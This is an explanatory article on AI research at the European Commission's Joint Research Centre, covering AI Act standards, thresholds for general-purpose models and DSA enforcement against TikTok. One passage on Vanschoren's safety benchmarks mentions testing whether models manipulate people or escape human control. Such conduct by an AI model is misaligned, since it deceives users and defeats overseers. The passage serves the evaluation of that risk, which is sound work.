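# Working on AI at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre

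## What is the Joint Research Centre, and what AI research does it do?

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the science department of the European Commission, the body that proposes EU laws and supervises how companies and governments apply them. It began as a nuclear research organisation under the Euratom Treaty. It keeps that expertise but now advises on almost all areas of EU policy, according to the Commission's *Joint Research Centre* page. Almost 3,000 people work there, according to the JRC's *Organisation* page, and they run 50 large research facilities. Francesca Campolongo's 2025 slides, *Digital transformation in Europe*, list a headquarters in Brussels and research sites in Geel (Belgium), Karlsruhe (Germany), Ispra (Italy), Petten (the Netherlands) and Seville (Spain). The AI researchers are most visible in Seville and Ispra.

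The JRC is a directorate-general, or department, of the Commission. It answers to Ekaterina Zaharieva, the Commissioner for Startups, Research and Innovation. Its Board of Governors, made up of senior people from the member states, advises on its strategy and finances. Unlike most other departments, the JRC doesn't run any policy of its own. DG CONNECT, the department for digital policy, drafts digital laws and enforces the Digital Services Act against large platforms. The AI Office, which is part of DG CONNECT, implements the AI Act and supervises general-purpose AI models. JRC researchers can test a recommender system, propose a definition, or warn that nobody knows how to measure what an article of a draft law requires, but others decide how to respond.

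The JRC's researchers are Commission employees, their director-general works under a commissioner, and the officials they advise are colleagues. So although the Commission describes the JRC's advice as independent, this arrangement probably protects the researchers better from companies' influence than from the Commission's.

Most of the AI work relates to one of two laws. The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do. It bans a few, sets requirements for "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, requires disclosure for some others and adds no requirements for the rest. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and are built into many products, have separate duties. These are heavier if a model is capable or widespread enough to pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale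 harm.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 covers online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Once the Commission designates a service with more than 45 million monthly EU users as a "very large" platform or search engine, the service must assess and reduce its systemic risks (in this law, harm to society from the service). The Commission made the first designations in 2023. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) launched the same year to give technical support to DSA enforcement, according to the Joint Research Centre's timeline of its AI work.

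### HUMAINT: from project to team

The JRC was studying AI before either law existed. HUMAINT, short for human behaviour and machine intelligence, started in 2018 as a project of the JRC's Centre for Advanced Studies. It brought together JRC staff and outside researchers to study how machine intelligence affects human behaviour, particularly people's thinking, social and emotional abilities, and decision-making. The JRC's *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)* page, dated March 2026, describes it as a "well-established" team. Its subjects now include recommender systems, facial processing, conversational systems and automated driving, and it develops methods for checking whether such systems are fair, transparent and open to human oversight.

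HUMAINT is a team, not a separate unit. The Joint Research Centre's *Open vacancy for researcher in trustworthy AI* (March 2026) places the work on human behaviour and machine intelligence in the algorithmic transparency unit, in Seville. The vacancy code contains the label JRC.T.3, where T is the directorate for digital transformation and data, which Campolongo directs, and 3 is the unit. The unit wanted someone to audit and evaluate recommender systems and generative AI, with protection of minors as a main concern, using benchmarks, user studies and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). For this post at least, the brief is more practical than the one of 2018, focusing less on what AI does to the human mind than on how to examine a particular system.

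*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (Tolan, Miron and colleagues, 2019), an early JRC study, examined whether machine learning could predict reoffending by young people in Catalonia better than an existing professional method, and whether it would treat different groups equally. In that method, SAVRY (Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth), an expert rates 24 risk factors as low, moderate or high, notes whether six protective factors are present, and then gives an overall judgement. The researchers had records of 4,753 people who had offended between the ages of 12 and 17 and finished a sentence in 2010, of whom 855 also had a SAVRY assessment. They counted rearrest by the end of 2015 as reoffending.

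They trained seven standard algorithms on three sets of inputs: demographics and criminal history alone, the SAVRY items alone, and both together. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing gives 0.5. Adding up the SAVRY items gave 0.64, and the expert's overall judgement gave 0.66. The best model, a logistic regression with all the inputs, reached 0.71, but demographics and criminal history alone gave 0.70. A justice ministry might therefore prefer a model that uses only existing records, because it needs no expert assessment.

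The cost showed up in the false alarms. For each group the researchers took the people who did not reoffend and worked out what share of them the model had nonetheless rated high risk. They then compared the groups:

disparity = false-alarm rate for foreigners ÷ false-alarm rate for Spanish nationals

A value of 1 means that the errors are equally common in both groups. The value for the machine-learning models was close to 2, so foreigners who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as Spaniards who did not reoffend to be wrongly labelled high-risk. The value for SAVRY was much closer to 1.

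The explanation lies mostly in the data, in which 46% of foreigners reoffended, against 32% of Spanish nationals. A model trained on those records tends to give foreigners higher scores, so a single cut-off wrongly flags a larger share of non-reoffending foreigners than of non-reoffending Spanish nationals. SAVRY totals, which ran up to 40 in this sample, averaged only about one point higher for foreigners. Deleting nationality from the inputs does not help much, since other inputs correlate with it. Models given only the SAVRY items still produced excess false alarms for young people of Maghrebi origin. A follow-up, *Evaluating causes of algorithmic bias in juvenile criminal recidivism* (2020), found that disparities can result from the gap in reoffending rates and from the influence of group membership or features correlated with it.

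These results call for caution because rearrest is not the same as reoffending, and if police watch one group more closely, its reoffending rate will look higher than it is. The 855 young people with assessments were also a riskier group than the rest. SAVRY, too, gave more false alarms for Maghrebi youths. The work dates from 2019 and covers a few hundred cases, so it is weak evidence of how well a current system would predict. The arithmetic that Tolan and colleagues rely on still holds. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once, so a court or a legislature has to choose between them.

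In 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft, JRC researchers contributed to an article that applied its risk classes to facial processing, according to the Joint Research Centre's timeline. Facial processing covers software that detects, identifies or interprets faces. The researchers identified 60 real uses and found that the risk class depended far more on the use than on the technique. The draft banned live identification of people at a distance for the police, with exceptions. Live identification at a distance for other purposes was high-risk, while most identification at close quarters carried minimal risk. Most emotion recognition needed only disclosure, but the law has since changed on that point. Shufti, a company that sells identity checks, lists emotion recognition as high-risk under the final Act, with the duties for such systems deferred to 2 December 2027. The article's method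 is still useful, but its 2022 classification is not a safe guide to the current law.

### AI Watch, the Scientific AI Hub and the counting of AI

The JRC has also tried to measure AI as an industry. With DG CONNECT, it developed AI Watch, which came out of the Commission's 2018 Coordinated Plan on AI. Until 2022, AI Watch monitored the EU's industrial and research capacity, member states' AI policies, and the uptake and impact of AI. Its interactive dashboards are still online, but according to the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* page, their data date from 2020 at the latest, before ChatGPT was released.

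The JRC launched the Scientific AI Hub in 2025, as it explains in *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026). The Hub is only loosely a successor to AI Watch, which mainly covered who was building and using AI and what governments planned to do about it. The Hub collects AI research from across the JRC's scientific teams, and it supports the Commission's strategy for AI in science by monitoring and evaluating AI models for strategic scientific research.

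Counting AI activity requires a definition of AI, so in 2020 the JRC published an operational definition with a taxonomy and a list of keywords. Its later method for digital technologies, DGTES (Digital Techno-Economic ecoSystem), also uses keywords. Analysts build a dictionary of terms for each of 15 digital areas. According to the JRC's notes on the keyword list, they then search collections of patents and other records for those terms, and the matching documents make up the "ecosystem". The organisations behind the documents are the "players". The JRC's *DGTES database 2022* defines a player as a company, university, research institution or government authority, but not an individual.

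The JRC's *Generative AI Outlook Report* (Abendroth Dias, Arias Cabarcos and colleagues, June 2025) used this method to count more than 72,000 players in generative AI and more than 149,000 activities, which are research publications, patent filings, and business or investment activities. China had 60% of the world's players, the United States 12% and the EU 7%. The European Commission's page *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?* presents these percentages as shares of global activities instead.

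The slip matters for how one reads the number. Seven per cent of 72,000 is about 5,000 organisations. With roughly two activities per player on average, most players can have left only a faint trace, perhaps a paper and a patent filing, and each of them weighs as much in the total as OpenAI does. Other measures in the same publication give a rather different picture:

| | Players, 2009–2024 | First patent filings, 2009–2023 | Machines in a list of the top 500 AI supercomputers |
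|---|---|---|---|
| China | 60% | 80% | a little over 200 |
| United States | 12% | 7% | 134 |
| EU | 7% | 2% | about 50 |

(The two American percentages vary by a point between the text and the charts.)

China has the most supercomputers on the list, but the United States dominates in computing performance. xAI's Colossus, a single American machine, has up to 200,000 AI chips, against 122,000 for the whole EU. A share of players is also a limited measure, because it doesn't show who has the best models, the most customers or the most computing power. Abendroth Dias and colleagues add that the United States remains the centre of commercial innovation and deployment. The share also covers everything since 2009, so it is a poor guide to who is active now. And a keyword search is presumably more likely to find a firm that advertises its generative AI than one that uses it without publicising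 it.

The JRC counts only the first patent application for each invention, so an invention filed in five countries counts once. But this count gives trivial inventions the same weight as important ones. The figures are more reliable for comparing the EU's research with its patenting. The EU ranks second in the world for publications on generative AI but files only 2% of the patents, which gives some support to the common complaint that Europe does good research but has little commercial success with it.

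### Papers, reports and briefs

The JRC publishes its work in several forms for different readers. The Catalan study was a peer-reviewed conference paper with a university co-author, and the researchers put their code and data online. Technical reports are for people who want to check how the JRC arrived at a number. One of them, *A policy oriented analytical approach to map the digital ecosystem (DGTES)*, documents the counting method. Science for Policy Briefs are for officials with less time. One introduces the same method and applies it to investment between 2009 and 2023, including EU funds and venture capital.

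The 2025 generative AI report is broader. Dozens of JRC staff wrote it as an overview for policymakers and do not present it as a definitive research analysis. Colleagues from a dozen Commission departments, including DG CONNECT, contributed or commented. The editors used GPT@JRC, the JRC's own platform for large language models, to help merge the contributions and make the style more consistent, and then reviewed the result.

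Both the technical report on counting and the 2025 report open with a disclaimer that the contents "do not necessarily reflect the position or opinion of the European Commission". The disclaimer gives the researchers some room to publish findings that are awkward for a policy department, and it leaves that department free to ignore them. It also means a company cannot treat a JRC report on the AI Act as the Commission's reading of the law, even when a commissioner has written the foreword, as one did in 2025.

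## How does JRC research feed into the AI Act?

JRC researchers contribute to the AI Act mainly by advising the people who write technical standards for high-risk systems. They also look for ways to measure general-purpose models, so that the AI Office can tell which ones pose systemic risk. In both cases the Act sets a goal and leaves others to work out how to check whether it has been met. For instance, software that screens job applicants must be accurate, but the Act doesn't specify how accurate.

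### From a request to a standard

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations that write European technical standards, work out much of that detail. The Commission starts the process with a formal request that sets out the legal requirements the standards should cover. It made the request for the AI Act in May 2023, more than a year before the law entered into force. It asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (the check a system must pass before it goes on the market).

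A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. Its members come from industry, universities and civil society, and apply through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission, its officials attend the meetings as observers and point out problems early, but do not draft. Each draft then goes through public consultation and a formal vote. After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

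The citation gives the standard its legal effect. If a company follows a cited standard, the authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A company may comply in another way, but then it has to show that its method works. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) adds that providers of certain high-risk systems can avoid an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. Most companies will therefore probably use the standards, although they are voluntary.

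### What JRC staff add

JRC researchers compare the standards with the law. In *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (2023), Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues examined the standards JTC 21 was then considering. They found that international standards already covered part of what the draft Act required, and that the committee planned to address many of the gaps. For the rest, they suggested using other existing standards or widening the scope of future ones.

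Those international standards come from ISO and IEC, the global counterparts of CEN and CENELEC. The European bodies can adopt them unchanged and often do. Almost a third of CEN's publications come from ISO. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 JRC brief by Josep Soler Garrido and six co-authors, explains why this works badly for the AI Act. The international standards mostly help an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, whereas the Act is about risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people a system affects.

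Risk management under the AI Act focuses on harm to the people a system affects. Suppose a company develops loan-scoring software that wrongly rejects some applicants who would have repaid. If the company considers only risks to itself, it will count lost business, fines and bad publicity, and it may reasonably decide that the errors cost less than a better model. The Act treats the wrongful rejections themselves as the harm, so the company has to identify them in advance, reduce them and test whether the reduction worked.

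Soler Garrido and his co-authors want a standard to specify what a provider must do and achieve, including tests with suitable metrics and thresholds, but they do not expect it to prescribe a remedy for every system. A document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, because it has no requirements to comply with. A standard with too many abstract requirements would be no better, especially for small companies.

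The Commission makes the same argument about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's, so the Commission asked for a new standard on quality management. This request cannot be credited to the JRC, because the Commission sent it in the same month as the JRC's first analysis and 17 months before the brief. The documents do show that JRC researchers and policy officials held the same view. The brief may have had more effect on a revision of the request, which the Commission was preparing at the time.

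### Late standards and later deadlines

The brief also warned that drafting was going more slowly than expected because committee members struggled to agree on what each standard should cover, and that companies needed the standards well before August 2026, when the first high-risk duties were due to apply. The standards were not ready in time, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. The EU adopted the final text on 29 June 2026. The law firm Cooley gives the late standards as the main reason for the delay.

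| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for recruitment or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into regulated products, such as toys or medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, was the first to complete the whole process. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still in public consultation in July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Danish Standards expected the drafts on bias and on data quality to enter consultation in September.

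The quality management standard had passed its final vote by 10 July and still needed three more months to reach the Official Journal. Drafts that were in consultation in July, including the risk management standard, where the JRC saw a large gap, have to go through revision and a vote first. They could well be ready before December 2027, but companies may have only a few months to apply them.

### Can a standard protect a right?

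Gornet and Maxwell doubt that technical standards suit this task at all. The EU developed harmonised standards for product safety, where a laboratory can test whether a toy contains too much lead. Whether a system violates someone's rights depends on the circumstances, and in the end a judge has to decide. They conclude that nobody can use a technical standard to certify respect for fundamental rights. They also question the legitimacy of the standards bodies, which are private and rely heavily on industry experts.

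CEN and CENELEC do not have the final say, which partly answers this objection. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and an authority can still rebut the presumption of conformity. The requirements in the JRC's brief are also mainly procedural, such as identifying risks, testing and keeping evidence, and Gornet and Maxwell accept that standards can encourage such good practice.

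This reply seems right about procedures, but it doesn't solve the harder problem. A standard can require a developer to calculate and report a gap in false alarms like the one in the JRC's Catalan study, but it cannot determine how large a gap a court should tolerate, and a certified company may think the matter is settled. The complaint about legitimacy also remains. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

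### Six studies on general-purpose models

The request for standards does not cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. A model is classed as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria such as benchmarks and numbers of users.

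Legislators agreed on these rules in December 2023, before anyone had settled how to apply them. The JRC did an internal study with two outside experts and concluded that it needed more research. It then ran a pool of 15 outside experts from September 2024 to June 2025, working closely with the AI Office. The experts wrote six studies, which JRC staff led by David Fernández Llorca and Emilia Gómez coordinated and edited. The JRC published the studies in October 2025, and the editors stress that the opinions are the experts' own. A research job at the JRC can therefore involve a good deal of managing other people's research.

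### Counting operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe two ways to estimate how much computation went into a model. One uses the design of the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the model needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which makes six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about

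6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

This is below the threshold of 10^25, which the same model would cross at about 24 trillion tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, about 6% below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters.

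The other method uses the hardware:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, that cluster would train the 70-billion-parameter model in about 11 days. A regulator can ask for both estimates and investigate if they differ widely. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method as the main one because it reveals less about how a company designs its models. But when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two results can differ by up to a factor of two, enough to put the model in this example above or below the threshold.

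Deciding which operations to count is harder. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experiments. They would also leave out the computation used to generate artificial training data, although they acknowledge that the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, list generating such data among the activities that make a model more capable.

They also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They argued that a threshold of 10^25 would make the AI Office deal with many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, when it should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. They knew that better training methods weaken this approach by letting developers reach the same capability with less computation, but they thought that computation was still growing faster than those methods were improving.

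Evidence from Anthropic now counts against that recommendation. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a threshold of 10^26 would have missed them. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish draws the same conclusion and says the company has recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

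These are one company's figures, and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so computation may be a better guide to other companies' models. But Anthropic is arguing for a limit that would cover more of its own products, which makes the argument harder to dismiss as self-serving. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and it is one of the few things a regulator can estimate before a model exists. It is therefore useful as a first filter, but it is a poor way to rank models, and any fixed limit will let more capable models through as methods improve.

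### Testing what a model can do

A more direct approach is to test the finished model. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines several benchmarks into one score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results on which models differ most. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the paper treats this combination as a measure of general capability.

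They took the results of more than 30 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge of many subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (difficult mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). They put the results on a common scale and calculated a weight for each benchmark. To score a model, one multiplies each of its results, as a fraction between 0 and 1, by the weight for that benchmark, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The weights are:

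| Benchmark | Weight |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 |

The regulator then picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. The paper's example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. A model with results of 0.70, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90, in the order of the table, scores about 1.14 and is above that threshold. With only 0.40 on the science questions, it would score 0.81 and fall below it. To save money, developers could skip the remaining tests if their model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro.

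The method takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but it quickly becomes outdated. The highest possible score is 4.90, and once the best models come close to that, their scores no longer distinguish them. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected in 2025 that HumanEval had become too easy, and they recommend reviewing the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a regulator would now need a much stronger reference model. A model could also lose its high-impact status without becoming less dangerous, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

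General capability isn't the same as danger, either. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes safety benchmarks as a second trigger. These directly test whether a model will manipulate people, escape human control, or help users do harm, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. All models would first take inexpensive tests of general capability, with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Full safety testing would follow only for models that scored high enough, showed warning signs, or were meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis.

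This saves money, but it is somewhat at odds with Vanschoren's reason for a second trigger, which is that a model of modest general ability can still be dangerous. A modest model that is unusually good at biology might never reach the full tests, because the first round doesn't check for that ability. The tests for cybersecurity are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage, so Vanschoren also wants human experts to probe the models.

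Both proposals depend on benchmarks that measure what they are supposed to measure. Both also cite *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a sceptical review by Maria Eriksson and six co-authors. Four of the seven, including Eriksson, worked as editors on the six studies. The review covers about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks. Some models were trained on the test questions, some tests do not measure the ability they are named after, and developers have reasons to chase high scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest remedies such as hidden test questions and a right for the regulator to repeat the tests, but these do not help if a benchmark measures the wrong thing.

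More thorough testing would cost more, and EU law requires burdens to be proportionate to their purpose. A paper in *Science* discusses this principle of proportionality in AI risk evaluations. Vanschoren's two rounds of testing are one attempt to apply it.

### Counting users

Some harms depend on how many people use a model. A slight political bias hardly matters in a chatbot with a thousand users, but it could affect public debate in one with a hundred million. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, so someone who only reads an article the model wrote does not count.

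Röttger and colleagues propose that companies offering a model to many users report monthly user figures, both for their own apps and for access through other software. The AI Office would add up the figures for each model. Surveys would not work, because people may know they use ChatGPT but rarely know which version of which model answers them. The Act already presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Röttger and colleagues do not set a threshold for individual users or settle whether the Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. They concede that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they think the harms they describe are almost certainly happening already.

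The two remaining studies are about what the law should count as a model. One sets out how to decide whether a model is general-purpose. A paper with almost the same title, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, does this by rating models in several cognitive domains and combining the ratings into a measure of generality. The other study uses changes in behaviour to decide when a modified model has become a new one.

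### Did the advice change the rules?

The JRC says it has given scientific support on the AI Act since 2020, and that the experts' work informed the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the duties of general-purpose model providers. The editors' note to the studies confirms part of this. The experts commented on the guidelines during the public consultation, and the AI Office worked closely with the pool, so they had better access than an ordinary respondent. It is less clear whether they changed the guidelines, since the JRC does not point to any passage that is different because of them. The guidelines also came out before the studies, so any influence must have come through drafts, comments and conversations, which leave little public record.

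The advice to raise the compute threshold is easier to check because it contains a number. Cooley's summary of the 2026 amendment mentions no change to the threshold of 10^25. Given Anthropic's figures, leaving it unchanged is probably better than raising it.

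## What does the algorithmic transparency team do to enforce the Digital Services Act?

The JRC's advice on the AI Act goes to people who write rules, but under the DSA its researchers work on cases against named companies. These researchers belong to ECAT, the algorithmic transparency centre, which examines how very large platforms recommend, rank and remove content. DG CONNECT leads the cases, and ECAT contributes people who can read technical documents, question a company's engineers and design an experiment.

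The DSA created the need for such a team by making platforms assess their own risks. A company has an interest in a mild report, and a lawyer can't easily tell whether its claims about an algorithm are true. Finding ways to test those claims was to be a core part of ECAT's work when the Commission launched it in April 2023, according to *Europe spins up AI research hub* (2023). The team had little time to prepare, because the Commission designated TikTok and other very large platforms that same month, and they had four months to comply and submit their first risk assessments, as BayFOR's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act* explains.

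ECAT is based mainly in Seville, in the same unit as HUMAINT, and has other staff in Ispra and Brussels. Technology Times reported a planned staff of 30 to 40 and more than 500 applications in the first recruitment drive. Those numbers date from the launch, so they are a poor guide to the team's current size.

The European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026) divides ECAT's work into three parts. For investigations, ECAT inspects and tests algorithmic systems and advises on how regulators and researchers can get data from platforms. Its research covers the long-term effects of these systems on society, and methods for measuring systemic risks and checking whether countermeasures work. It also networks with universities, civil society, national authorities and industry.

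### Audits and inspections

In the DSA, an "audit" is a check done by an independent firm, not by ECAT. Article 37 requires every very large platform to hire and pay such a firm to check, at least once a year, whether the platform is meeting its duties. The firm gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. ECAT works for the Commission, which chooses what to examine and can use ECAT's findings to fine the company.

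Platforms also pay for the Commission's supervision, through an annual fee under Article 43, but they cannot choose their regulator as they can their auditor. The JRC adds to the confusion by using "auditing" in job advertisements to mean the technical examination of algorithms. Someone who applies to audit algorithms at ECAT will work on the Commission's inspections and tests, not on the yearly reports.

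### From a risk report to a case file

A March 2026 Joint Research Centre vacancy describes the work of an applied data scientist on ECAT's enforcement team. The jobholder may analyse platforms' risk assessments, request information about their algorithms and data, design experiments, build tools for inspecting AI systems, and produce evidence for infringement cases. These AI systems include recommender and moderation systems, generative AI, and AI agents.

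An investigation can start with the platform's own report. Article 34 requires the platform to assess its systemic risks every year, including risks from the design of its recommender system. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) reviews TikTok's 2025 report from the outside and gives a good sense of what an investigator looks for.

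TikTok acknowledges in the report that repeated viewing of similar videos, which it calls "Concentrated Content", can harm well-being even if each video complies with its rules. But it groups this problem with excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rates the risk of the group as a whole as medium-high before countermeasures and medium after them. Readers therefore can't tell how much the recommender system contributes to either rating.

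The main countermeasure is a model that spaces out similar videos. TikTok doesn't say how much repetition the model allows. It supports the lower rating by citing removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that the spacing model deals with videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals is not evidence of whether the model works. Someone who clearly understands what a measure is supposed to change can find this kind of mismatch without access to TikTok's code.

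Next, the Commission can demand information from the company under Article 67, and it can use Article 40 to demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works and how the company tested it. It can do this before it opens formal proceedings under Article 66. False or incomplete answers can lead to a fine of up to 1% of annual turnover. The Commission often sends a company several requests. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the clothing retailer Shein received its third in November 2025. Technical staff matter at this stage because they can make requests specific, and specific requests are harder to answer vaguely. For example, a company may respond to a request for "data on user well-being" with promotional material, but if asked how many times minors open the app between midnight and 5 a.m., it has to give a number or refuse.

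Investigators can also test a recommender system from outside. Suppose they set up 20 accounts that watch every sad video to the end and skip everything else, and 20 control accounts that watch all videos for the same length of time. They then count the sad videos among the next 200 recommendations. If the first group gets 60 on average and the control group 10, watching sad videos has multiplied exposure by six:

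increase in exposure = 60 ÷ 10 = 6

They could then repeat the test with a safeguard switched on. A fall from 60 to 55 would suggest that the safeguard has very little effect.

Such a test shows what the feed can do, but not how often real users see the same results, since they don't behave like scripted accounts. To find that out, investigators need the company's own records. The most useful are probably its A/B tests, which show two versions of a feed to randomly chosen groups of users and compare what they do. If TikTok showed a screen-time reminder to one random group and not to another, it could tell whether the reminder shortens sessions. The JRC's vacancy lists experience with A/B testing and with inspecting recommender systems as advantages.

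If written answers aren't enough, the Commission can interview people who agree to it (Article 68) and inspect a company's premises (Article 69). During an inspection, it can demand access to the company's IT systems and algorithms and have staff explain them. It can also order similar access to monitor compliance (Article 72). In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before the investigation is over (Article 70).

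DG CONNECT then turns the results into a legal argument. The Commission sends the company preliminary findings, and under Article 79 the company can examine the file and reply. The company's engineers know the system better than ECAT's analysts do, and they will look for mistakes such as a badly chosen control group or a misread column, so another analyst must be able to follow and repeat every step of ECAT's work. The Commission also consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The Commission can then accept binding commitments from the company (Article 71) or find a breach (Article 73) and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Article 74). If the company still doesn't comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments (Article 76).

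### The case against TikTok

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to Matheson's *EU Commission finds platform's 'addictive design' breaches DSA*. On 6 February 2026, it reached the preliminary view that the app's design was addictive and breached the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system.

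The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists the evidence: TikTok's risk assessments, its internal data and documents, its answers to multiple requests for information, a review of the scientific research, and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. The list doesn't mention ECAT. It closely matches the tasks in the vacancy, so ECAT may well have contributed, but outsiders can't tell which part.

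The Commission's accusation has two parts, which need different proof. The first is that TikTok assessed the risk badly because it disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. To prove this, the Commission only has to show that the signs were important and that TikTok left them out, not that infinite scroll made anyone ill. It can do that largely from documents.

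The Commission also argues that TikTok's countermeasures don't work, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parental controls demand time and skill from parents. These arguments about design are plausible, but a comparison of how long people use the app with and without the tools would be stronger evidence, and the Commission's summary doesn't mention one. If the case reaches a court, good experiments would help most on this point.

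The Commission was less careful with the figures it gave journalists than in its written findings. In the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson says that TikTok has 170 million users in the EU and that most of them are children. This can't be right, because the EU has only about 80 million people under 18. The statistic that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok is more relevant to the case.

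The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks (including at night), and adapt its recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be about $11 billion.

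In July 2026 the Commission issued further preliminary findings against TikTok, on the protection of minors, according to Isola. On 6 November it preliminarily found TikTok's "For You" feed in breach as well. The more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can trap people in "rabbit holes" of content about sadness, isolation or body image, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Martin's (2026) *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. TikTok can still contest all of these preliminary findings.

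### Fines and commitments

The first three fines under the DSA came to €870 million in total:

| Company | Fine | Date | Main breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million | 5 December 2025 | Misleading blue checkmark, inadequate advertising archive, too little data access for researchers |
| Temu | €200 million | 28 May 2026 | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | €550 million | 2026 | Poor assessment of the risk from illegal products, and weak measures against it |

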